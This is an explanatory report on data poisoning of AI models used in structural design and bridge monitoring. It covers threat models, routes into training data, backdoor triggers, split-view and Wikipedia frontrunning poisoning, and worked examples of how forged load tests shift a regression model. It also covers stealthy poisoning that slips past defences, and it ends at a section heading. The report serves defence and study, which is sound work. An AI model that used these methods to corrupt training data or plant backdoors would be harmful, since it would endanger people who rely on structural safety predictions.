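# Data poisoning in AI for structural design and safety monitoring, and the controls against it

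## What data poisoning is and which engineering models it can affect

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of an AI model's training data so that the model gives outputs that serve the attacker. The attacker does not need to tamper with the software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks on AI published by the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers later attacked spam filters, malware detectors, image recognition, and tables of medical and financial data.

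Structural engineers came late to machine learning, but they now use it to estimate the load a column can carry and to judge from vibration whether a bridge has changed. These models learn from collected records, and an attacker would target those records.

### How a model learns from examples

Engineers normally calculate a column's strength with a formula from a design code. Developers of a learned model instead train it on a table of tested columns. Each row lists one column's width, height, concrete strength and amount of steel, followed by the load at which it failed. The failure load is the label, the answer attached to a training example. Predicting it is a regression task because the label is a number on a continuous scale.

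Training is a search for the internal settings, or parameters, that bring the model's predictions close to the labels. A common measure of closeness is the mean squared error:

E(θ) = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Here n is the number of rows, xᵢ the description of column i, yᵢ its measured failure load, and f(xᵢ; θ) the model's prediction under the parameters θ. One widely used method, gradient boosting, starts with the same guess for every column, such as the average failure load. It then fits a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs) to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the tree's correction to the prediction, and repeats this a few hundred times. The formula contains no mechanics, so a row with a false failure load influences the parameters just as a true one does, and squaring the errors gives it more influence if it lies far from the rest.

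Hoang, Tran and Ngo (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction of the axial load capacity*, built a model of this sort for reinforced concrete columns strengthened with a jacket of ultra-high-performance concrete. They gathered data on 105 specimens from 14 published studies, with 17 inputs for each. Their best model reached an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation in strength). Its average error was 177 kN, roughly nine per cent of the average capacity, and it clearly outperformed the American and European design codes. Hoang and colleagues also checked every entry against the tables and figures in its source study, which catches copying mistakes but would not catch a value that was already false in the source.

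A classifier learns in much the same way, except that its labels are categories. Suppose accelerometers record a bridge's vibration, and each recording is labeled "healthy" or "damaged". Damage usually makes a structure less stiff, which lowers the frequencies at which it vibrates. Training places a boundary between the two groups, and the classifier labels a new recording according to the side it falls on.

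A structural change may alter a bridge's natural frequencies only slightly. In 2019, engineers strengthened deficient connections on KW51, a steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium. Yan (2026) reports in *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* that the repair changed the bridge's natural frequencies by only 0.3 to 2.7 per cent. Jian, Stoura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* that traffic, wind and temperature can change a structure's behaviour as much as damage does, or more.

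Recordings of real damage are also rare, so many monitoring systems learn from a baseline period alone. Jian and colleagues score each new recording by its distance from the baseline and raise an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the baseline scores. Their method requires the structure's condition to stay the same during the baseline period, but the structure need not be sound. Yan's detector compresses each minute of vibration into a reduced set of patterns learned from the baseline period, rebuilds the signal from those patterns, and uses the remaining error as the score. Nobody writes labels in such a system, but choosing the baseline in effect labels every recording in it as normal.

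A missed fracture does not prove tampering, because a detector that nobody has tampered with can also miss damage. In Yan's results, such a detector flagged 35 per cent of the recordings from before the repair at KW51 and passed 99 per cent of those from afterwards without an alarm. At Vänersborg in Sweden, where a member of a lifting railway bridge had fractured, it could barely distinguish the periods before and after the fracture, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

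### What AI does in structural engineering today

*Responsible AI in structural engineering* (2025) reviews literature on faster simulation, monitoring, design optimisation, and the prediction of wind, earthquake and traffic loads. *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, a guidance page from the UK-based Institution of Structural Engineers, lists more everyday uses: finding codes and standards, creating finite element models, designing elements, writing reports, and assessing existing structures. To study poisoning, it is useful to ask where the training data for each of these uses comes from.

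A surrogate model is a fast learned model that replaces a slow engineering calculation. This is often a finite element analysis, in which software divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces and movements in each. *A Dual-Graph Spatiotemporal GNN Surrogate for Nonlinear Response Prediction* (2026) describes a surrogate for a reinforced concrete beam under two point loads. The researchers reproduced one laboratory beam in the simulation package Abaqus, checked the simulation against the physical test, and then varied the load positions to generate the training set. Because the surrogate learned from simulated results, a false material property in the simulation would affect every record derived from it.

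Capacity models, like the one for jacketed columns, learn from laboratory tests, and their datasets are small because each row requires testing a specimen. Mammadli, Yazici and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Axial Load Capacity*, used 261 buckling tests of steel storage rack columns, and 54 of them, about a fifth, came from one publication. *Machine learning framework for predicting the shear capacity of demountable bolted connectors* used 146 samples. Both teams turned their models into tools for practising engineers. Mammadli and colleagues' tool is a web page where users enter dimensions or upload a file of them and get a load in kilonewtons, but they cannot see the 261 rows of data behind the result.

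Engineers assess a structure's condition from images and from sensors fixed to it, and the sensor-based approach is called structural health monitoring. *Roadmap* (Laflamme, Blasch and Ubertini, 2026), a survey of AI in this field by several dozen specialists, found that very few AI methods have reached working systems and that the shortage of labelled data is probably the largest obstacle. One way round the shortage is to train a damage classifier on simulated structures and then adapt it with a little field data from the real structure in normal operation. All the examples of damage then come from simulation, as do some of the healthy ones.

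Language models are used for drafting and code lookup, and increasingly for analysis. They first learn from very large collections of general text. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) lists systems that write analysis code, produce structural drawings and design reinforced concrete. One listed system, for building-code compliance, was fine-tuned, meaning it was trained further on a smaller specialised dataset. Other systems retrieve the information they need when asked a question. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes one, MASSE, that combines code retrieval with simulation and safety checks.

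How far engineers should trust such systems is changing. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, guidance that includes material from June 2025, tells engineers to expect invented equations, keep the design code at hand, and not rely on a language model as an independent checker. The tools have improved since. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran nine language models through 50 standard analysis tasks, three times each, and counted an attempt as a success only if every step from structural model to report passed. With specialised engineering tools and guidance, the models succeeded in 82.9 per cent of attempts, and the best model in 97.3 per cent. With generic guidance, they succeeded in 22.0 per cent. In the generic runs, 87.0 per cent of attempts produced a structural model that passed the basic check, but only 25.0 per cent matched the reference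 structure. Such errors matter for poisoning too, because an engineer who glances at the output may see a complete model and miss that it describes the wrong frame.

### What counts as poisoning and what does not

Vassilev and colleagues divide a model's life into a training stage, when it learns, and a deployment stage, when it meets new inputs. Data poisoning happens in the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. These examples are called poisoned records. In a label flip, the attacker changes the label and leaves the input alone, for example by raising a measured failure load in the column database from 1,400 to 1,900 kN without changing the column's dimensions. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the input instead, and the label still looks right to a reviewer. An example is a slightly distorted recording from an undamaged bridge,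 correctly marked "healthy". Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can reach the sensor feed but can't influence how an inspector later labels the recordings.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model and leaves the training data untouched. For example, an attacker might alter a vibration signal so that a well-trained classifier returns "healthy". The model itself is still sound and will classify later, unaltered signals properly. Poisoning lasts longer because the fault is in the model's parameters and remains until someone retrains or replaces the model.

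Prompt injection affects language models. An attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read while it works, such as a line in a supplier's data sheet telling it to skip a check. This attack also leaves what the model has learned unchanged.

The library of standards that a retrieval system quotes from is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues note that such a system's knowledge can change without retraining. If someone edits a load factor in the stored copy of a code, the system will give wrong answers for as long as the edit remains. To an engineer this looks much like poisoning, but strictly it is not, because no training takes place. It would be poisoning if a firm fine-tuned a model on the same altered copy.

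Accidental errors can also spoil a model, such as when a technician enters a strength in the wrong units or a sensor works loose. So can drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives, for instance through the seasons or ageing. NIST's classification leaves out these non-adversarial flaws.

The engineering profession defines poisoning more broadly. The Institution of Structural Engineers calls a dataset poisoned when it has been "corrupted by low quality or inaccurate data", whatever the cause, and recommends version control so that a firm can go back to a working copy. The cause hardly matters for that remedy, but it matters a great deal for detection. Accidental errors are scattered and have no common direction, so they partly cancel out. An attacker chooses which records to change, pushes them all the same way, and tries to keep each one plausible, so a check that finds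 accidental errors may well miss an attack. In the rest of this report, "poisoning" has the narrower security meaning, and accidental faults are called "data errors".

### What the attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by aim into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. NIST's classification was inspired by this one. Most of the work the survey reviews concerns image recognition. The structural examples below are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

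The crudest aim is general degradation, which means making the model wrong so often that it is useless. Security researchers showed this by training a spam filter on spam that included many words from ordinary letters, which caused it to block legitimate mail. Similarly, an attacker could alter the training labels of a bridge damage classifier to make it raise so many false alarms that the owner switches it off. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because they lower the model's measured accuracy.

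A targeted attack tries to make the model give a specific wrong answer. Suppose a contractor wants one under-strength column design to pass. The contractor could overstate the failure loads in the column database only for similar columns, such as slender ones with thin jackets, and the model would still give good predictions for nearly everything else. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target cases in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because the target cases may be a handful among thousands.

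The third aim is a backdoor, a learned response that occurs only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A poisoned damage classifier might label recordings correctly for months, yet return "healthy" for any recording that contains a certain faint tone, however badly the bridge has cracked. The attacker teaches it this by adding the tone to some training examples that carry the label "healthy". A backdoor requires more access than the other two aims, because the attacker must both alter the training data and supply the trigger when the model is in use. The attacker need not use a computer to supply the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition in which the triggers were sunglasses and earrings, and on a bridge a small vibrating device near a sensor could conceivably serve the same purpose.

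## Where an attacker can reach the data

To poison a model, an attacker needs write access to something the model will learn from. In a monitoring system, this could be a sensor, a network link, a database or a file that an analyst prepares for training, each controlled by different people. If a model learns from public data, an attacker can alter that data without entering the owner's systems.

### From the sensor to the saved model

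An accelerometer bolted beneath a bridge deck turns movement into a voltage, and a nearby logger turns the voltage into numbers. Anyone who can climb to the girder, such as a maintenance worker, a contractor or a trespasser, could move, swap or shake the sensor without a password. Someone who can log in to the logger can do more with less effort. If the logger's settings state a sampling rate one per cent higher than the true rate, software will calculate every frequency as one per cent too high. The repair at KW51 caused frequency shifts of a similar size, so such an error could imitate a real structural change or hide one.

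The logger sends its readings to a server by cable, radio or mobile network. An attacker can change them on the way if the link lacks working protection against tampering and the attacker can get between the logger and the server, for instance by taking over the gateway that collects readings from all the sensors. The firm that maintains the gateway already has that access.

The server adds the recording to an archive that may go back years. Database administrators, data engineers and outside contractors often have permission to change this archive, and an intruder who steals one of their passwords gains the same access. The archive is a better target than the sensor because an attacker can search the whole history and alter the few records that matter most, instead of affecting only future recordings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written jointly with American,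 British and New Zealand agencies, tells organisations to protect data against insiders as well as intruders from the moment they take it in.

An analyst then matches the recording to an inspection report and labels it "healthy" or "damaged". An attacker can flip a label with just access to the analyst's account or the help of an inspector willing to write a false report. If the system learns only from a baseline period, whoever sets that period's start and end dates has the same control over what counts as healthy.

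Some organisations also pay outside workers to label data, and might well do so for photographs of cracks. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, in which 25 to 35 per cent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. The workers who gave those responses were not necessarily malicious, but a malicious worker would be hard to pick out among them.

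Monitoring models often learn from features, such as the strength of the vibration at each frequency, which a script calculates from each raw recording and saves in a new file. Anyone who can edit the script or the file can poison the model without changing the raw recordings. Hershkovitz adds that this conversion tends to conceal tampering because it standardises and compresses the data. An engineer may notice an odd failure load in a table of structural columns, but hardly anyone will notice a few odd values in a row of 1,640 numbers, the length of one training example in a laboratory study described below.

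Before training, the analyst sets some examples aside as a test set. Anyone who controls this split can hide poisoning done elsewhere. They can leave similar poisoned records in both the training and test sets, so that the model scores well for reproducing the false answers, or remove the records that would expose the poisoning from the test set. Either method requires access to the training script or to a list of file names, and in a small firm one person may manage both the script and the list.

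Training produces a saved file of parameters. Someone with write access to the folder that holds it, or to the update server, can replace that file, and a later audit of the training records would find nothing wrong. Hershkovitz classifies direct changes to a model's parameters as model poisoning, not data poisoning, though an attacker may combine the two.

Data reaches design models by a shorter route. A technician reads a column's failure load from a testing machine, a researcher publishes it in a table, and another team copies the table into a database. Each of them can change the number, and anyone who receives it later can check it only by breaking another column. For a surrogate model, the access that matters is control of the simulation's inputs, which the engineer who sets up the simulation usually has.

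In federated learning, several owners train one model by sharing model updates but not their data. This adds an entry point for attackers at each owner, and the central server cannot inspect the data behind an update. If a dozen bridge authorities trained a damage detector this way, an intruder at the one with the weakest security could affect the model that all twelve use.

### A threat model for structural health monitoring

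Champneys, Green and colleagues found no earlier work that directly addressed adversarial attacks on structural health monitoring, so in *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (2021) they proposed a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Their attacker wants a damaged structure to pass as sound, or a sound one to appear damaged. Missed damage can end in collapse, while false alarms cost money in needless inspections and, if frequent enough, will make the owner stop believing the system.

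They group the ways in under three domains:

| Domain | What the attacker reaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Sensing equipment, during training or later use | Planting an impostor sensor, feeding a real sensor false signals, eavesdropping |
| Data storage | Stored training data and model data | Physical or digital break-in |
| Implementation | The structure and parameters of the model | Abuse of trusted access, deception of staff, espionage |

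The domains are a useful start, but they suit evasion better than poisoning. In storage and implementation, Champneys and colleagues worry mainly that an attacker could read the training data or the model's parameters and use them to design more deceptive inputs. Poisoning requires the attacker to change something. An owner may have good reason to let consultants and university researchers read years of monitoring data, but very few people need permission to edit it. Labelling also has no domain of its own, although an inspector can flip a label without touching a sensor or breaking into a server.

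The threat model also separates attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and usually represents an insider. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Public authorities that certify monitoring systems could require vendors to disclose their designs. Disclosure would make it harder to sell a malicious or substandard product, but it would also help white-box attackers. This risk seems smaller for poisoning, because a published design may help an attacker choose which records to alter but does not let the attacker alter them.

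The experiment in the same paper was an evasion attack, though it is easy to mistake for poisoning. Champneys and colleagues trained a classifier on unaltered recordings of a three-storey test structure at Los Alamos National Laboratory, made while a shaker vibrated it in 17 different conditions. To imitate damage, the original experimenters had fitted a bumper that knocked against the structure as it moved. The classifier was right on 98.6 per cent of 500 new unaltered recordings and never labelled a damaged state as undamaged.

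The researchers then trained a second network to make small changes to each recording before the classifier received it. With full access to the classifier's internal workings, the attack made 99.58 per cent of the damaged recordings pass as undamaged and all of the undamaged ones appear damaged. Many of the altered signals looked much like the originals. When the researchers repeated the attack without this access, it still caused errors in almost every case, but the altered signals were much less convincing.

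The attack used the classifier's training data, which may be one source of the confusion, but it changed neither that data nor the classifier's parameters. Poisoning appears in the paper only as a category, called "training attack". The 99.58 per cent figure therefore does not show how well poisoning would work on the same structure.

### Two routes into public datasets

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could be sure of getting altered material into a dataset collected there. Both depend on the delay between one person checking a page and another copying it.

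Split-view poisoning applies to datasets that are lists of links. A very large image dataset may contain only web addresses and captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains will have expired since the list was compiled, and anyone can buy an expired domain and put a different image at the old address. The list does not change, but everyone who downloads the images after that receives the new image with the old caption.

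An attacker can gain control of some of a dataset's images cheaply by buying lapsed domains that it links to. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, and the same share of COYO-700M, another large set. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its compilers spent collecting links.

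To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60 per cent of trials, so an attacker who cannot edit the captions can still succeed. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

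Frontrunning poisoning works on sites that anyone can edit and that publish periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on a snapshot, which English Wikipedia produces twice a month. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker who edits one shortly before its turn may get false text into the snapshot. The text stays there even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later.

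Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. An edit succeeds only if it is made before the snapshot reaches the article and is still there when it does. The researchers combined their predictions of snapshot times, usually accurate to about half an hour, with 18 months of records showing how fast volunteers undo edits. They chose the timing that gave the highest average success across all articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English.

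The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent figure without editing any pages. They expected limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below it, although an attacker interested in only a few articles could try repeatedly. Some later accounts miss the distinction between a calculation and an attack. Hershkovitz, for example, lists the work on Wikipedia and LAION among prominent real-world poisoning cases, but it was a study of what an attacker could do.

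Neither figure applies to the small datasets behind most structural models. A table of 105 column tests, for example, has no links to expired domains that an attacker could buy. The closest structural equivalent would be a collection of crack photographs published as a list of links, and checking the hash of each download would block that attack.

### Models that arrive already poisoned

Engineering firms rarely train a large model from scratch. They usually download one and adapt it with their own data. If the original developer trained the model on poisoned records, the adapted version may inherit the effects even if the firm's own data are clean. For example, a bridge owner who adapts a classifier trained on simulated damage depends on the supplier for all of the classifier's damage examples.

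Hershkovitz describes several ways a poisoned model can reach its users. A company that trains models for customers can alter the data or the training process and hand back a model with a backdoor. An intruder can replace a legitimate model's file on its server, or change a link to point to a different file. An attacker can also upload a model under a name similar to that of a trusted one. Hershkovitz's example is PoisonGPT, a deceptive language model that imitated the open model GPT-J and otherwise appeared to behave normally.

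One poisoned model can affect many users, who may have no access to the data it was trained on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises users to ask developers for assurances about their data sources and to consider requiring formal certification that a model is free of known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromised data, a developer who has missed the poisoning can still sign it honestly.

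### Motives and documented cases

Hershkovitz names states, criminals, business competitors, activists and insiders as possible attackers. According to Hershkovitz, insiders with a grievance tend to do obvious damage, while those recruited by an outside party are more likely to plant something subtle and lasting. In construction, hypothetical attackers include a supplier whose product keeps failing its tests and an owner who cannot afford to close a bridge. Publicly documented cases include protest, workplace sabotage and commercial fraud, but none of the cases below involved an attack on a structural model.

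The clearest declared attempt at poisoning is Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in early January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They ask website owners to hide links to corrupted training data where AI companies' web crawlers will find them. An anonymous participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies and that the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. If developers trained models on enough of it, engineers who use those models to write analysis code could receive faulty code. At the time of the report, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could filter the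 material out.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group on data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since its creation in January. Such groups had once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false story that President Trump had died of rabies. That incident does not show that anyone poisoned a model, because the summary may have just repeated a retrieved page.

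ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected, and it denied reports of more than $10 million in damage. The apparent motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. ByteDance confirmed that an authorised person had interfered with training, but its statement did not describe any change to training data, so this is not a confirmed case of data poisoning.

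Two Japanese scandals come closer to structural data, although neither involved AI. In October 2017 the steelmaker Kobe Steel admitted falsely stating that about 4 per cent of the aluminium and copper products it had shipped over the previous year met customers' specifications. Fortune (2017) reported that dozens of staff took part and that the practice may have gone back ten years. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* confirms that some staff altered inspection results and others invented test data for products nobody had measured. Kageyama reported in *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal* that executives had known about the practice and ignored it.

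A year later KYB, which makes oil dampers that reduce the shaking of buildings in earthquakes, admitted to falsifying quality data since 2003 and possibly since 2000. At least 900 buildings had products that could be affected, according to Arab News' *Japan orders quake shock absorber maker to replace parts after fake data*, though officials saw no risk of collapse even in a severe earthquake. Taking apart, reassembling and reinspecting a damper that had failed inspection took about five hours, and KYB officials told reporters that staff had changed the figures to avoid this delay. At least eight people were involved, according to Global Construction Review.

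These two cases show only that authorised people have falsified such data, in one case for at least 15 years. They were not data poisoning, since nobody was trying to change what a model learned. But a model trained on the false figures would have learned to overrate the product, because staff had reason to turn failing results into passing ones and no reason to do the opposite. Permissions that keep outsiders out of a database would not have prevented this, because the people who entered the false figures were authorised to enter data.

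## How altered records change a model that predicts strength or load

KYB's staff were not trying to influence a model when they falsified their damper data. An attacker who wants to influence one has a harder task, because they must predict how the victim's model will respond to forged records. Those records have no effect on the model until someone trains it on them, and the genuine records in the training data then reduce the error they introduce.

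### The attacker's problem

Security researchers write this as an optimisation with two levels:

Attacker: choose P so that H(V; θ*) is as large as possible

Victim: θ* = the θ for which E(T ∪ P; θ) is smallest

T is the set of clean training records and P is the set of poisoned ones, so the victim trains on the combined table T ∪ P. E is the training error, usually the mean squared error, and θ* is the set of parameters that training produces. V is a set of clean records that the attacker holds out, and H measures how badly the trained model performs on them. The attacker exploits the victim's normal training process, which fits the model as closely as possible to the available data.

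Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) extended this formulation from classification to regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. The choice of H determines the type of attack. If H is the average squared error over all of V, the attacker wants to make the model's predictions worse in general. If V contains only slender columns with thin jackets, the attack targets those columns. A contractor who wants them overrated would also need H to distinguish overestimates from underestimates, because squared error treats both the same.

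An attacker cannot retrain the model on every possible set of forged records. For linear regression, the attacker can use calculus to work out how a small change in one forged record would move the fitted line, and so make the records more harmful step by step. For neural networks, researchers have to approximate this calculation. Neither method is sure to find the most harmful set, so a better method might increase the model's error more than published results report.

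### One forged test among ten

Suppose an engineer has ten unaltered test records in which the failure load is exactly 10x, where x is a measure of column size that takes each whole-number value from 1 to 10. The engineer fits a straight line through the origin by least squares. Its slope is the sum of (x × load) divided by the sum of x², or 3,850 / 385 = 10, which is correct.

Now someone adds a forged test at x = 10 with a failure load of 200, which is 100 too high. The sums become 5,850 and 485, and the slope rises to 12.06. The model then overestimates every column by about 21 per cent, including small ones, even though the forged record is for a large one. A forged test at x = 1 with a load of 110 is also 100 too high, but it raises the slope only to 10.26.

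A short formula explains the difference. If the forged record has size c and lies an amount e above the honest line, then

change in slope = c · e / (385 + c²)

At c = 10 this comes to 1,000 / 485, and at c = 1 to 100 / 386, so the same error shifts the slope about eight times as much at the far end of the range. Statisticians use the term leverage for how far a record's inputs are from those of the other records, or in this example from zero, because the line must pass through the origin. A record does harm only if it has both leverage and a false value. An accurate test at x = 10 has just as much leverage as a false one but leaves the slope at 10.

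Leverage also helps to hide the forgery. After training, the forged record at x = 10 lies 79 above its new line, while the one at x = 1 lies almost the full 100 above its line. The record at x = 10 does more harm but has the smaller error, because it pulls the line further towards itself.

A load of 200 would be easy to notice beside a correct value of 100. A more careful attacker might add three tests, at x = 8, 9 and 10, with loads of 104, 117 and 130. Each load is 30 per cent too high, so the three points lie on the line 13x, and they raise the fitted slope to 11.17.

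| Records added to the ten honest tests | Fitted slope | Overestimate of every capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 0% |
| One at x = 10, load 200 | 12.06 | 20.6% |
| One at x = 1, load 110 | 10.26 | 2.6% |
| Three at x = 8, 9 and 10, on the line 13x | 11.17 | 11.7% |

Once the engineer has fitted the line, the forged loads lie about 16 per cent above it and the genuine ones about 10 per cent below it. The three forgeries would still be easy to spot against ten tests that fall exactly on a line, but real test results scatter. The column model by Hoang and colleagues, which nobody tampered with, had an average error of roughly nine per cent of the average capacity. A few points 16 per cent above the line would look like strong specimens in data like that.

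The example is small, and three records out of thirteen is a large share. With a hundred genuine tests spread over the same sizes, the single forged load of 200 would raise the slope only to 10.25.

### What the experiments on regression found

Jagielski and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. They used three public datasets covering patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third of them for training, and poisoned between 4 and 20 per cent of the training set. They attacked four versions of linear regression, which differ mainly in how they penalise large parameters.

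In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its original value. Because this measure squares the errors, that corresponds to a typical error about twelve times as large. In the warfarin results, poisoning a fifth of the training data changed one model's predicted dose by 139 per cent or more for half the patients. Poisoning 8 per cent of the data changed it by 75 per cent or more for half the patients.

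Jagielski and colleagues also worked out that each step of the optimisation moves a forged record's value further from the original line and moves its inputs in the direction that keeps turning the line the same way. The records end up near the corners of the permitted range, with extreme inputs and an extreme value, like the forged test at x = 10 but in more dimensions.

Relative to the original error, the attacks did the least damage on the loan data, which fitted a straight line poorly even before the attacks. The researchers suggest that when genuine records lie close to the line, forged records can be placed further from them and have more effect. If this also applies to other kinds of model, a close fit, such as the R² of 0.983 for the jacketed columns, does not protect a model against poisoning.

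An attacker also does not need to see the victim's training data. When the researchers designed the forged records using a substitute dataset from the same source, the attacks usually worked about as well, although one attack on a house-price model lost half its effect. Structural engineers publish many of their column tests, so substitutes for a dataset of column capacities are easy to find.

These results come from linear models, but few capacity models are linear. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested three non-linear models and four linear ones on 26 datasets. A simplified version of the 2018 study's attack, which places forged records in the corners, barely affected the non-linear models. With 10 per cent of such records, a neural network's mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 0.055. Genuine records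 seldom lie in the corners, so a flexible model can fit the forged ones there and stay accurate elsewhere.

Forged records harm a flexible model only if they contradict honest ones. Müller and colleagues therefore kept the inputs realistic and moved the value to be predicted to the opposite end of its plausible range. The squared error of most models doubled when such records made up 4 per cent of the data. The main exceptions were two models designed to resist outliers. When forged records made up 2 per cent of the warfarin data, the median model's average error rose by 29 per cent, and about a fifth fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20 per cent of the correct one.

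The warfarin dataset pools data from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7 per cent each on average, so one dishonest contributor could have done nearly all of this alone. Structural datasets can depend far more on a single source. One publication supplied about a fifth of the rack-column tests that Mammadli and colleagues used. Nothing suggests that those tests were falsified, but a fifth is also the highest share of data that Jagielski and colleagues poisoned.

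The jacketed-column model is built from decision trees, unlike any of the seven models that Müller and colleagues tested, but the way trees work suggests what to expect. A tree sorts columns into groups and corrects the predictions for each group by its average error. In a group of five columns, raising one failure load from 1,400 to 1,900 kN raises the group's average by 100 kN and leaves distant groups nearly unchanged. An attacker would therefore find it hard to spoil the whole model this way, but could make it overrate a single type of column while its predictions for other types stay good.

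### Forged records that stay close to honest ones

Most of the early attacks aimed only for the greatest damage, and the records they produced were often conspicuous. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker a second aim, to avoid detection. Their attacker maximises

α · (damage) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

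where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only damage counts. As α falls, the forged records move in from the extremes towards the edges of the band where most honest records lie. The three forged tests on the line 13x are a crude version of the same idea.

The researchers tried this on loan rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances, against both linear regression and neural networks. Each stealthy record did less damage than an unrestrained one, but stealthy records got past the established defences, including trimmed fitting, which discards the records with the largest errors. Against the most cautious attacks, most of the defences left the model worse than no defence would have. Once enough forged records have shifted the model, honest records can have the larger errors, so trimming discards them instead.

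This attacker needs more records, and some of the results involve poisoning more than a fifth of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker could alter this much by noting that organisations tend to buy many identical sensors from a few suppliers, so an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. The argument applies better to a bridge with fifty identical loggers than to a table of laboratory tests, where each false row may need its own false paperwork. The attacker in these experiments also knew the training data and the type of model, but not which defence the victim would use.

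All three studies measure how large the errors become but not whether the predictions are too high or too low. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mention overestimating the target value as a possible aim of an attack but do not test it. The direction matters in design because overestimating capacity uses up the safety margin, while underestimating it mostly wastes material. For a model that predicts wind or traffic load, underestimates are the dangerous errors. The worked example shows that it is not difficult to push a simple model in one direction, but the published error increases do not show how far an attacker could push a realistic one.

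### Why each further record adds less

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, worked out mathematically how the effect grows with the poisoned share. In their model, half the training examples carry the label −1 and half +1, and the inputs are pure noise, so there is nothing real to learn. The attacker takes some of the −1 examples, adds the same fixed pattern to each and changes their labels to +1. Linear regression on this data then gives a new example that contains the pattern an average score of

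μ = 2a²p / (1 + a²p)

where p is the poisoned share of the data and a is the strength of the pattern. This simple form applies to large datasets with more examples than inputs and no penalty on large parameters. Without poisoning the average score would be 0.

While the poisoned share p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so doubling p nearly doubles the effect. As p grows, the curve flattens. For a pattern of strength 5, poisoning 1 per cent of the data gives a score of 0.40 and 2 per cent gives 0.67, whereas going from 10 to 20 per cent raises the score only from 1.43 to 1.67.

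They analyse a backdoor attack rather than a shifted capacity line, but the column example follows a curve of the same shape. One forged test at x = 10 with a load of 200 raises the slope by 2.06, two raise it by 3.42 and ten by 7.22. The rise stays below 10 however many the attacker adds, because a slope of 20 would fit the forged records exactly. Since the curve flattens, removing five of the ten forged tests still leaves a rise of 5.65, which undoes only about a fifth of the damage.

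Granziol and Flynn state that their theory does not extend to deep networks, but they saw a similar steep rise and plateau in their experiments on image classifiers.

### Label flips and clean-label poisoning

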